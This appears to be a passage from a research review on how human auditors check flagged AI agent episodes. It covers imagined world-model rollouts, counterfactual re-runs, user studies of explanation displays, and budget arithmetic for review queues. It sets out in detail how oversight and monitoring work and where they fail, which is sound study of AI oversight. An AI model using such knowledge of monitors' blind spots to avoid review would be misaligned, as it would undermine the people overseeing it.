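Vakalis also found a limit to using disagreement between several versions of a model as a warning signal. For PreJEPA, disagreement correlated with prediction error at 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy, but only at 0.03 when they were random. If an agent has started to behave very strangely, agreement between the versions may be weak evidence that their predictions are accurate.

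### How long a correction lasts

An auditor who notices a wrong detail in a rollout may want to correct it and see whether the predicted future changes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long such corrections last in *RolloutFaith*. They replaced part of a world model's internal state with the values it would have had after receiving the real image, then let the model continue by itself for eight steps. They compared the result with an uncorrected rollout that used the same actions and random noise.

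In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the correction raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the correction and 61.3% without it, so the gain had shrunk from about 24 percentage points to 9. The effect was unusually large in this example. Across all the CoinRun tests of the same model, the average gain was 6.2 points at first and 3.4 points over the next eight steps.

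Yao and colleagues tested three world models on three tasks each. The corrections improved later predictions in all nine combinations, but in five of them the average benefit shrank for predictions further ahead. In three combinations, the average gain over the eight later steps was larger than the immediate gain.

This may be because the correction doesn't reach some parts of the model. In DreamerV3, the researchers corrected the latent state for one frame but left the model's running memory alone, so the correction could affect later frames only by entering that memory. When they reset the memory to its uncorrected values, the benefit to later frames disappeared. A frame can therefore look right while the memory that shapes the next ones is still wrong.

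These corrections used the real image, so they contained the right answer. Yao and colleagues also tried ten methods that have to estimate the correction, and most had small or inconsistent effects. Alrasheed and colleagues found that the effect of a single correction by their detector disappeared immediately, so they had to repeat the correction at every step to keep any benefit.

If an auditor corrects an imagined obstacle and the final outcome stays the same, the obstacle may still have mattered, because the correction may not have lasted long enough to affect the outcome. The auditor should check that the obstacle is still in the right place in the later frames.

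### What to check before relying on a picture

A lifelike picture by itself shows only that the decoder can turn a latent state into a plausible scene. Before writing in a verdict that an agent "expected" the scene, an auditor should check several things, roughly in this order:

1. Find out whether the agent used rollouts to choose its actions during the flagged episode. If it didn't, the film isn't its plan.
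2. Decode the current frame without any prediction and compare it with the camera image. Look for missing objects as well as wrong ones.
3. Run the model forward with the actions that the agent really took, and compare the film with the recording. The comparison shows how many steps ahead the model is accurate in this situation.
4. Give the model different actions. If the film hardly changes, it can't show what the agent's own actions were supposed to achieve.
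5. If the verdict depends on something hard to see, such as speed or force, measure it separately.

If the rollout passes, the auditor can reasonably say that the model predicted roughly this outcome, at least for the first few steps. For an agent that plans at run time, knowing the prediction can help explain an accident. If a robot knocks over a glass and the chosen rollout showed the arm missing it, the fault is probably in the prediction. If the rollout showed the arm hitting the glass, the planner's score probably gave too little weight to the damage. These faults need different fixes, but camera video of the accident would look the same in both cases.

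None of the papers discussed in this section reports testing how well people judge decoded rollouts, so they provide no hit rate, false-alarm rate or reading time. The number of pictures gives some idea of the work involved. A PushT episode with LePlanner can contain ten plans of five blocks each, so viewing the actual, re-encoded and imagined rows for every final plan would mean looking at 150 pictures. An auditor would probably start with the plans made just before the episode went wrong.

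## Re-running an episode with one thing changed

If a robot arm knocks over a glass, the video shows the spill, and a decoded rollout may show what the arm's world model predicted. Neither shows whether the glass would have stayed upright if the arm had moved more slowly. To find out, an auditor can go back to a moment before the accident, change one thing and let the agent continue.

### Three procedures

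Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for several procedures that need different equipment and answer different questions.

- To alter an observation, the auditor edits what the agent saw, for example by removing the glass from the picture, and checks which action the policy now picks. This needs only the saved network and its inputs, including the agent's memory of earlier frames if it has one.
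- To substitute an action, the auditor restores the simulator to the moment before the agent acted, makes the arm move differently and runs the episode to its end. This needs the simulator's complete saved state, control over its random events, and a model of how any other people or vehicles would respond.
- To use a learned world model, the auditor makes either change inside the model and looks at the predicted result. This needs no simulator, so it may be the only option for a real robot whose surroundings nobody can restore exactly.

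If removing the glass changes the chosen action, the glass influenced the choice, but this doesn't show that the choice caused the spill. If the action stays the same, the policy may have ignored the glass, or something else may have been enough to produce the action. An arm that slows down near glasses and near the edge of the table will slow down at the edge with or without a glass. The auditor would have to remove both to see the effect of either.

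Replacing one of the agent's actions and re-running the episode shows whether the outcome depended on that action, as long as the simulator is accurate, but not why the agent chose it.

A re-run in a world model shows only what the model predicts, and the previous section described models that were bad at predicting the effects of actions. But if the agent planned with that model, even a wrong prediction can explain its choice. The agent may have rejected the slow movement because the model wrongly predicted that the arm would drop the plate.

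### Harm in 30 of 100 re-runs

A single re-run can mislead when chance plays a part. Suppose small differences in friction and sensor noise affect whether the glass falls. The auditor runs the episode 100 times with the agent's action and 100 times with a slower movement, and the glass falls 30 times and 10 times. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

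Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The result is 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.0021 + 0.0009), or about 9 to 31 percentage points. The agent's action very probably made the spill more likely in this simulator. The interval doesn't account for errors in the simulator, such as a glass that is too light.

The auditor may also want to know whether the slower movement would have prevented this particular spill. If the two rates are exact, at most 10 of the 30 spills could also have happened with the slower movement, so it would have prevented at least two-thirds of them.

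Reusing random seeds can give a more direct answer. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. One re-run with the original episode's seed shows what the slower movement would have done under the same conditions. Using the same 100 seeds for both actions also makes the comparison more precise. If the glass falls with both actions on 10 seeds, with only the agent's action on 20, and with only the slower movement on none, the interval narrows to about 12 to 28 points.

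A simulator used for these re-runs should have a separate random number generator for each source of chance. If all the sources share one generator, changing an action can change the order in which the program uses the numbers, so later random events will differ even with the same seed.

The auditor also has to decide what to substitute. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, some methods use an action that the user suggests, while others search for one automatically. Searching makes lucky results more likely. If 20 movements each knock over the glass 30% of the time, and each is run 100 times, the best-looking one will typically have only 21 or 22 spills. The auditor should therefore retest the winner with new seeds.

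### Machine time and auditor time

Re-running a 25-second episode 200 times at normal speed takes about 83 minutes on one machine, or a little over eight minutes on ten. The auditor has to choose when to make the change, what to substitute and what counts as harm, but doesn't have to watch the runs if a program can reliably recognise a fallen glass. Otherwise, someone has to watch up to 83 minutes of video.

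Detecting a difference in rare harms takes many more runs. If one action leads to harm in 3% of runs and the other in 1%, 100 runs of each give an interval for the difference of about −2 to 6 points, so the auditor can't tell which action is worse. With 1,000 runs of each, the interval narrows to about 0.8 to 3.2 points, but the machine time rises to nearly 14 hours. Altering an observation takes much less machine time, because the network has to run only once for each change.

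### Drawing the scene the agent needed

An auditor often knows what the agent should have done and wants to know why it did something else. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, answer this with a picture of the scene in which the agent would have done the right thing. To DreamerV3's usual world model they add a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action between them:

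Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

The reverse model is trained on the agent's recorded experience, played in reverse order. To explain a mistake, the model starts with the action that the user expected and the state it would have led to, then works back to the state that should have come before. A decoder draws that earlier state. For example, if the agent walked past a cow instead of collecting milk, the picture might show the cow in a different place.

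Singh and colleagues tested these pictures on 70 people recruited online, who watched agents try to make coffee in a simple game with invented recipes. In each of four episodes, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Everyone saw a video and four stills from it, one showing the moment the agent first went wrong. With each still, 37 of the participants also saw a picture of the scene the agent had needed.

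The participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Minutes with pictures | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% | 4.37 | 3.80 |
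| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% | 2.91 | 3.16 |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The pictures more than doubled accuracy without making people slower, and the improvement was significant for each of the four changes. The times include watching the video and writing a short explanation, so they are closer to the time a real review takes than the 20-second answers in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

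The agents were unusually easy to explain, however. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted them, so each agent learned one fixed layout and couldn't cope with changes. The reverse model learned from the same layout, so its picture mostly showed the original kitchen, and people could find the answer by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well, but the study had no group that saw one.

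An agent trained in many kitchens might accept the milk in a dozen places, but people who see a picture of only one might think it needed the milk there. In the study's hardest case, the cause was less obvious because the missing object wasn't part of the recipe, and nearly three-quarters of people with the pictures still got the answer wrong.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the agent would have acted correctly in the generated scene. The reverse model learns only which scenes usually came before an action. An auditor could find out what the policy would do by giving it the picture, but Singh and colleagues don't report such a test.

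People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the agents. This isn't an improvement for an auditor, because the agents had performed badly in all four videos.

### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues tested whether altered observations could reveal a fault that people couldn't find by watching. They trained an agent to play Space Invaders with the part of the screen that showed its own ship covered. The agent could still clear all the enemies.

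One program redraws a game picture with a small change that should make the agent choose a different action. It first compresses the picture into a code that contains as little information as possible about what the agent would do. It then adjusts a version of the agent's latent state until another action becomes more likely. Finally, a generator network draws a new picture from the code and the new action probabilities. The user sees the original, the altered picture and a copy of the original with the differences highlighted.

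Sixty people without machine-learning expertise played the game for five minutes and watched a full episode by the flawed agent and one by a normal agent. They said which agent had a fault and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Half of them then studied altered versions of 20 screenshots, ten from each agent, and answered again. The other half instead saw real frames that a program had found by searching 25 million recorded frames. For each screenshot, it looked for a frame that the agent's network represented similarly but in which the agent acted differently.

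| Display | Picked the flawed agent: before | After | Named the fault: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

A random guess would get both the agent and the fault right 12.5% of the time, so seven or eight of the 60 people should have named the fault by chance after watching the videos, but none did. The videos probably misled them, because an agent that moves its ship successfully doesn't look as if it can't see the ship.

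The altered pictures helped because, in those for the flawed agent, other objects changed but the ship never moved. In the real frames, many things differed at once, often including the ship's position, which hid the fault. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the real frames helped people pick the flawed agent.

Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each of the 20 screenshots. They also saw a chart of their answers before making the final choice, and several said it influenced them a lot. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from combining evidence across screenshots, which an auditor with one flagged frame couldn't do.

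### Pictures that don't change the agent's mind

An altered picture is supposed to show a situation where the agent would act differently. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) checked this in *GANterfactual-RL* by feeding such pictures back to the agents. When the pictures came from Olson and colleagues' method, the flawed Space Invaders agent chose the intended action only 17% of the time, and the normal one 18%. Three Pac-Man agents chose it 20% to 28% of the time.

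The test itself may have caused some of these failures. The agents normally receive four consecutive frames, but Huber and colleagues had only one altered frame and repeated it four times, which removes all signs of movement. Their own method faced the same problem but still produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time.

Olson and colleagues' participants found the right fault even though most of the pictures they saw were wrong about what the agent would do. The pictures correctly showed which object didn't matter, and participants needed only that to answer the question. The same pictures would be poor evidence for a claim such as "the agent would have moved right if this alien had been missing". An auditor can remove most of the bad pictures by running the policy on each one and discarding those that don't produce the intended action.

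Huber and colleagues then asked people which objects mattered most to the three Pac-Man agents. The average score out of three was 0.80 for people who saw only ordinary game states, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' pictures and 1.65 with the new ones. But the researchers had excluded seven of the 30 people in the group with the new pictures and nobody in the group without pictures. Excluding people for reasons such as never looking at the pictures could have left a more careful group. The pictures didn't help people choose the best agent for a given purpose, which also requires knowing which strategy works best in the game.

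A generated picture can also show a situation that could never arise. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoids this by starting from the current state and searching for a sequence of real actions that leads to a state where the agent would make the desired choice. It runs each sequence several times to estimate how reliably it leads to such a state. People who had seen RACCER's examples correctly predicted the agent's actions in new situations 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for people who had seen pictures made with Huber and colleagues' method.

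This is a modest improvement over a weak alternative. Huber and colleagues hadn't designed their method for small grids like the one in this game, and about a quarter of the method's pictures broke the game's rules. RACCER didn't help people choose between agents either.

### Changed actions in a simulator

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) paused an agent at a random moment, let a second program steer it somewhere unfamiliar, and then gave control back. People watched videos of what the agent did next. The videos were meant to prepare them for places the agent rarely reached by itself.

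The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room maze and usually failed from another. After watching ten videos, people saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behaviour from three clips. Those who had watched the steered episodes were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those who had watched ordinary episodes selected for important moments and 4% for those who had watched randomly chosen ordinary episodes. Guessing would give 33.3%.

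Each group had only ten people, but 4% is far below chance. People in that group had seen the agent do well in familiar surroundings and probably expected it to do well everywhere. The steered episodes seem to have corrected this belief without teaching people what the agent would do instead. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed from a given position, people were right 69% of the time with steered episodes and 63% and 64% with the others, but the difference wasn't significant.

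In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) looked for actions that would have prevented a failure. Their program tries altered versions of the last five actions before a simulated car crash and keeps only those that avoid the crash when everything else happens as it did originally. It favours small, recent changes that also work when the other cars behave differently. It found at least one solution for 89% of 247 crashes, and on average the solutions worked in 85% of re-runs with different traffic.

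A fix for one episode doesn't always work in others. In a simulated farm, ACTER found a way to save the tomato plant in all 62 failures, but the reported chance of the fix working in other weather is zero. (This may be an error, since many of the plants died only because the agent didn't harvest them in time.)

Gajcin and Dusparic then showed 60 people ten crashes. Half the participants saw which action to change and what to replace it with, and the other half saw only which action to change. Both groups then judged nine new crashes without explanations. Seeing the replacements made no measurable difference. The two groups picked the right action to change 42.6% and 42.2% of the time, and found a replacement that would prevent the crash 17.0% and 18.5% of the time.

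People who had seen the replacements still rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the agent. The evidence for these differences is fairly weak, because none of the researchers' eight comparisons would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for making that many. But Huber and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which understanding improved and satisfaction did not, so ratings are a poor way to choose between these displays.

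### Why some explanations helped

The biggest difference between the coffee study and ACTER is probably when people saw the explanation. Singh and colleagues' participants could look at the picture while judging the failure it explained. In the ACTER study, people had to learn something general from ten crashes and apply it to new ones from memory. An auditor can usually look at the re-run while judging a flagged episode, so the coffee study is closer to an audit in this respect. The ACTER result is more relevant to training auditors with examples.

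That can't be the whole explanation, because people who used RACCER also did somewhat better on new situations. But they only had to predict one move in a simple grid game, while the crashes required people to follow several cars over several steps and work out how a different action would affect every car.

The successful displays also reduced the problem to comparing two pictures. In the coffee game, an object was in the wrong place or missing. In Space Invaders, the flawed agent's ship stayed still in every altered picture. But if a robot brakes half a second too late, the two scenes may look almost identical, so the auditor needs to see the timing or the rate of harm instead.

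The studies also used different comparison groups. Singh and colleagues compared their pictures with no explanation at all, while Gajcin and Dusparic compared ACTER with an explanation that already identified the faulty action. Their result shows that adding the replacement didn't help, but it doesn't show that the explanations as a whole were useless, because every group received one. The participants were mostly non-experts, and Frost and colleagues suggest that developers with time to get to know an agent might do better.

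None of these studies showed people a count, such as "harm in 30 of 100 runs with the agent's action and in 10 of 100 with a different action". A count leaves less to interpret than a picture or a film, so re-runs may help an auditor more than these studies suggest.

### Re-running real traffic

According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far used counterfactual explanations of such agents only in simple environments, such as Atari games and grid worlds. Companies that test self-driving cars re-run recorded traffic, but mainly to find out whether a car would have crashed, not to explain its choice to a reviewer.

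Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses such re-runs when a person behind the wheel takes over from the software. The simulation continues as if the person had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warns that this shows what could have happened, not exactly what would have happened. The other driver might have reacted differently and avoided a simulated collision, or been distracted and turned a simulated near miss into a real collision.

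*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a simpler approach, in which the simulator replays recorded movements up to a chosen point. The self-driving car then acts for itself, while the other vehicle continues along a fixed path. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the other vehicle can't respond to anything the car does differently.

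Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the re-run, the self-driving car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after 18.75 metres. If the car behind follows its recorded path at a constant speed, it hits the self-driving car after about 2.6 seconds. A driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would stop 5 metres short, but one who reacted after 1.5 seconds would hit it. The verdict on the self-driving car's braking therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the other driver.

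Waymo's 2020 paper suggests giving each outcome a probability based on a range of human responses. This would be like the 100 re-runs of the falling glass, but would vary reaction times instead of friction and sensor noise. The probabilities would still depend on choosing realistic reaction times.

Some questions about a crash can be answered without modeling how other people would have reacted. In the San Francisco crash described earlier, Exponent calculated how early the Cruise car would have had to brake to avoid the pedestrian. She had already been thrown into its path, so earlier braking would not have changed how she moved before contact. The calculation is therefore more trustworthy than a claim about how another driver would have responded.

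An auditor can also change the scene to see how close the car came to failing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes changing the positions or speeds of other road users in recorded scenes to make an emergency manoeuvre more likely. If a pedestrian steps out slightly earlier and the car still stops, the first stop probably wasn't luck.

The simulator also needs checking. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company checks the simulator's assumptions about how its own car performs with closed-course tests. These tests can show whether the simulated brakes match the real ones, but not how an unsuspecting driver would respond on a public road. Waymo didn't consider either simulation or real driving enough on its own to decide whether its cars were ready. Its current simulator may represent other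 drivers better than the one it described in 2020.

An auditor can start by re-running a flagged episode with nothing changed. If the recorded collision doesn't happen again, something is missing from the simulation or the saved state. If it does happen again, the auditor still has to find out how the simulator moves the other vehicles. A car that just follows its recorded path will match the recording in this re-run, but that path may become unrealistic once the agent does something else.

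## Minutes and errors per verdict under a fixed budget

The more time an auditor spends re-running one flagged episode, the less is left for the others. To choose a display, an audit team needs to know how long a verdict takes with it and how often the verdict is wrong. The table below lists measurements from the studies described so far. Brackets in the accuracy column show the score expected from guessing, and an empty cell means that none of those studies measured that value.

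| Display | Audit question | Minutes per verdict | Accuracy | Main source of error | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text log | Where and why did the agent go wrong? | 8 to 40 | | Long logs; unclear boundaries between labels | Badave and colleagues, Deshpande and colleagues: expert reviewers |
| Video of similar moments | Which goal does the agent have? | 0.35 | 53% (25%) | Different goals produce similar movements | Towers and colleagues: 100 people online |
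| Clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS | What triggers the fault? | 45 for three tasks | 1 of 5 people | Clips leave out the trigger | Amitai and colleagues: 5 graduate students |
| Searchable clips | What triggers the fault? | 45 for three tasks | 4 of 8 people | People stop searching too early | Amitai and colleagues: 8 graduate students |
| Chart of expected rewards | Which goal does the agent have? | 0.35 | 35% (25%) | People misread the chart | Towers and colleagues: the same 100 people |
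| Driving records after a crash | What did the software detect and do? | | | Missing data; reader doesn't know the software | |
| Saliency map | Which goal does the agent have? | 0.35 | 22.5% (25%) | Bright areas don't show a reason | Towers and colleagues: the same 100 people |
| Decoded imagined rollout | What did the world model predict? | | | Wrong predictions; agent may not have used them | |
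| Picture of the scene the agent needed | What had changed in the kitchen? | 3.6 | 65% (6%) | Picture shows only one suitable scene | Singh and colleagues: 37 people online |
| Altered game pictures | Which object can't the agent see? | At least 10 | 60% (12.5%) | Agent often wouldn't act as the picture implies | Olson and colleagues: 30 non-experts |
| Re-runs from unfamiliar places | What will the agent do there? | | 36% (33%) | People learn that it fails, but not how | Frost and colleagues: 10 people |

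The questions differ in difficulty, so the accuracy column isn't a ranking. Finding a missing milk carton in a kitchen with one fixed layout is much easier than working out a long-term goal from a few seconds of play.

The shortest times also exclude the time people spend learning to use the display. Towers and colleagues' participants took a median of 14 minutes and 8 seconds to complete the whole survey, but 16 answers at 21 seconds each come to less than six minutes. Instructions and ratings took up much of the rest. Once people know a display, an extra picture may add little time. Huber and colleagues found that people spent about as long on the main tasks with altered pictures as without them.

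The studies don't report how accurately people read text logs because they had no independent answers to check readers against, but disagreements between readers give a minimum error rate. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step that caused each failure. When two of them labelled the same log, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. If each log has one right answer, at least one reader was wrong in every disagreement, so the average reader was wrong at least about 30% of the time.

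People agree much more often on whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students reviewed the actions and screenshots of three agents that operate a computer. Two readers agreed on between 89.2% and 98.6% of episodes for these agents.

### How many bad episodes ten hours will catch

Suppose a team has B minutes, F flagged episodes and a display that takes t minutes per verdict. The number of episodes it can review is

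n = min(F, B/t)

Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. On average, the team will catch n·p·h bad episodes and wrongly condemn n·(1 − p)·f good ones. The chance that a condemned episode really is bad is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Since n appears in every term, it cancels:

P(bad | condemned) = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

As with Bedi's detectors, the chance that a flagged log is actually bad depends heavily on the base rate. Badave and colleagues' model judge was right about roughly 80% of the logs it flagged as bad, in a collection where 68.3% were bad. If 10% of the logs were bad, the same judge would be right about only 17% of those it flagged.

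Suppose the team has 600 minutes and 200 flagged episodes, of which 10% are bad. It can use a quick display or a slow one.

| | Quick display | Slow display |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per verdict | 3.6 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Episodes reviewed | 167 | 20 |
| Bad episodes caught | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Good episodes condemned | 30 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a condemned episode is bad | 27% | 67% |

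The team catches about 11 of the 20 bad episodes with the quick display and about 2 with the slow one. If it also had every slow verdict checked as thoroughly as Deshpande and colleagues checked their labels, at about 110 minutes per log, it would get through only five episodes and catch an average of one bad episode every two audits.

These inputs are illustrative, because the studies measured different tasks. The 3.6 minutes and 0.65 come from the coffee game, where people explained a failure they already knew had happened, so the 0.65 isn't a true hit rate, which requires a mix of good and bad episodes. The 30 minutes come from Deshpande and colleagues' GAIA logs, where annotators listed every error instead of giving one verdict. The slow display's hit rate and both false-alarm rates are assumptions.

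### When the slow display is better

While there are more flagged episodes than the team can review, n is B/t, and the number of bad episodes caught is

B·p·(h/t)

B and p are the same for both displays, so the one with the higher h/t catches more bad episodes. In the example, h/t is 0.18 for the quick display and 0.03 for the slow one. Better accuracy can't close that gap, because a hit rate can't exceed 1. Even a display that never misses a bad episode will catch fewer than the quick one if it takes more than 5.5 minutes (3.6/0.65) per verdict.

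This rule stops working once the team has enough time. With the quick display, the team can review all 200 episodes in 720 minutes and catch 13 bad ones, and more time won't raise that number. With the slow display, the team catches more than 13 after about 4,300 minutes, and 18 if it has 6,000.

The rule also treats false alarms as free, but condemning a good episode may mean stopping a robot or retraining a policy that worked. Let c be the cost of one wrong condemnation, as a fraction of the value of catching one bad episode. The net value of the review is then

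n·p·h − c·n·(1 − p)·f

This is 10.8 − 30c for the quick display and 1.8 − 0.9c for the slow one. The slow display is better once c exceeds about 0.31. Above 0.36, review with the quick display does more harm than good.

The formulas so far assume that the team reviews episodes in random order. If the automatic check gives each episode a suspicion score, the team can start with the most suspicious. Suppose 15 of the 20 bad episodes are among the first 20 in the queue. On average, the team then catches 13.5 of them with the slow display, but can't catch more than 13 with the quick one, even if it reaches every bad episode.

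But that takes a very good ranking. If the scores of good and bad episodes follow two bell curves of equal width, the check would have to score a random bad episode above a random good one about 97% of the time. Choghari and colleagues' best model for first-person clips did so 80% of the time. At that level, only about 8 of the 20 bad episodes would be among the first 20, and an auditor using the slow display would catch about 7 of them. Badave and colleagues report 90.8% on the same measure for a yes-or-no flag that records whether an agent justified its answer clearly. But such a flag only sorts the queue into two groups, so the auditor wouldn't know where to start within each.

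A team can also order the queue by the program's uncertainty, which is the baseline in *PairAudit* (2026). Each item's score is 1 minus the probability of the program's most likely label. An item that is 98% likely to be an attack scores 0.02 and one that is 55% likely scores 0.45, so reviewers see the second item first. This order makes sense if the team will accept the program's high-probability labels anyway, but it is a poor choice if the team wants to confirm as many bad episodes as possible.

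*PairAudit* keeps the number of reviews fixed and uses some of them to test whether a different selection would correct more errors. The test reviews count against the budget even if the team keeps the original selection. The method assumes that every item takes equally long to review, as the budget model does with its single value of t. This is clearly wrong for text logs, since some are many times longer than others.

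### A quick look followed by a re-run

A team can use more than one display, glancing at every episode and then spending longer on the ones that look bad. Suppose an auditor spends one minute on each of the 200 episodes, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. This takes 200 minutes and flags 16 bad episodes and 36 good ones.

The auditor then re-runs those 52 episodes with something changed, spending 7.5 minutes on each to choose the change and read the results. If this second stage has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the team catches about 14 bad episodes and wrongly flags about 2 good ones. The whole review takes 590 minutes. The two-stage review does better than either display alone, although these rates are again invented.

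Machine time could become the bottleneck. Re-running each of the 52 episodes 200 times, at 25 seconds per run, would take about three days on one machine or seven hours on ten.

The calculation also assumes that the second stage doesn't repeat the first stage's mistakes. Suppose that in 10 of the 36 good episodes, the gripper hid the gap between itself and the object, so the robot seemed not to have let go. If the auditor judges the re-runs from the same camera, all 10 will probably look bad again. The team would then wrongly condemn about 11 good episodes instead of 2, and the chance that a condemned episode is bad would fall from 89% to 56%. The team might also be more confident in those 10 verdicts because both stages agreed.

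Bad episodes that pass the first look are a worse problem, because nobody re-runs them. The example has four, and even a perfect second stage wouldn't recover any of them. Automatic approval before human review, as in Choghari and colleagues' tests, has the same weakness.

To label text logs, Liang and colleagues had a model propose suspicious passages for a person to check. They chose a model not among the automatic auditors they later tested, so that no auditor would be scored against labels its own model had helped produce. This guards against one kind of shared error, but different models can still miss the same things.

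In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted the labels for coding agents' logs, but two people then reviewed each complete log. They could find errors the draft had missed, but the full review used up much of the time that a first stage is meant to save. For *LongRCA Bench*, a model wrote only factual summaries to help readers navigate, without suggesting where the fault was. This is probably a good compromise for an auditor, though a summary can still leave out the important step.

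Another safeguard is to review a random sample of all the episodes, including those that passed the first look. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulation with 48 kinds of episodes. Correcting an automatic judge with 600 human labels collected beforehand left an average error of 0.188, partly because the labels included too few examples of some kinds of episodes. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 0.077. When people instead labelled a random 12% of the episodes under evaluation, the error fell to about 0.02. Each mistake found in a sample of that size represents about eight in the whole set.

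The sample would take up a lot of the budget in the example. Twelve percent of the 148 episodes that passed is about 18, and reviewing them at 7.5 minutes each takes about 133 minutes. The team could then re-run only about 36 of the 52 suspicious episodes, and would catch about 10 bad ones instead of about 14. The sample would also have a 60% chance of containing none of the four missed episodes. But over ten batches of this size, it should contain about five of the 40, enough to show that the first look has a problem.

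This works only if the people reviewing the sample have a display that shows what the first display hides, such as footage from another camera.

### Dividing scarce time among reviewers

Most research on dividing limited review time concerns fraud. A program flags suspicious bank accounts or payments, and analysts have time to check only some of them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take in each batch. It tests its method with two alert programs, one set to flag 5% of legitimate cases and the other 15%.

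That setting determines both F and p. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes are bad, and the automatic check flags 60 of them at the 5% setting and 80 at the 15% setting. Including false alarms, it flags 555 episodes at the 5% setting, about 11% of them bad, and 1,565 at the 15% setting, about 5% of them bad. If the team has 600 minutes and reviews flagged episodes in random order with the quick display, it would catch about 12 bad episodes at the 5% setting and between 5 and 6 at the 15% setting. A more sensitive check therefore leads the team to catch fewer bad episodes unless it has more time or a good ranking.

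Reviewers also differ in skill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that if one analyst is better than the others at everything, that analyst should get only the hardest cases. Suppose Ana gets 90% of hard cases and 95% of easy ones right, Ben gets 50% and 90% right, and each has time for 100 cases. If Ana takes 100 hard cases and Ben takes 100 easy ones, they get 180 right. If they swap, they get 145. Ana's time is best spent on the cases where she most outperforms Ben, which excludes any so hard that both of them guess.

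To apply this, a team has to know how accurate each reviewer is on each kind of case, and that data is expensive to collect. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) therefore simulates 50 fraud analysts with different biases and uses them to compare methods in 300 test scenarios. This makes experiments cheap, but the results depend on how closely the simulated analysts resemble real ones.

The budget model also assumes that reviewers work as well in the tenth hour as in the first. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, lists earlier work that models analysts' fatigue. It also covers deadlines, since a suspicious payment goes through if nobody reviews it in time. An audit of a robot that is still operating has a similar deadline, because the robot may repeat the failure while its episode awaits review.

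A team may eventually want to stop reviewing episodes that nearly always turn out to be good. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) bases this decision on random audits whose outcomes are already known, and leaves cases with too little evidence to the analysts. If a team reviews 300 random episodes from a low-risk group and finds no bad ones, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group are bad, assuming the reviewers never miss a bad episode. At 3.6 minutes per episode, this takes 18 hours.

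These works on fraud offer methods, simulations and frameworks. None is a field trial comparing ways to divide work among real reviewers, and none covers the displays in the table. They are more useful for deciding what a team should measure than for predicting how many bad episodes it will catch.

### No direct test of text against other displays

None of the studies discussed here gave some auditors a text log and others a textless display of the same episodes, then compared their times and errors. The worked example therefore shows what would follow if the two displays had those times and error rates, but it can't show that a quick picture is better than a log.

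Towers and colleagues came closest, but the text in their study wasn't a log. User tests of any kind are uncommon in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents that learn from rewards, only 16 of which included a user study.

In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators examined failed episodes of agents that operate a computer, using one interface that showed the agent's reasoning, tool calls, screenshots and recordings. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on the exact step that caused the failure 85.8% of the time, about twice as often as the readers in *LongRCA Bench*. The screenshots and recordings may have helped, but the episodes, instructions and annotators also differed. *CUADebug* had the right material to test the effect of each display directly, but every annotator had all the displays, so their effects can't be separated.

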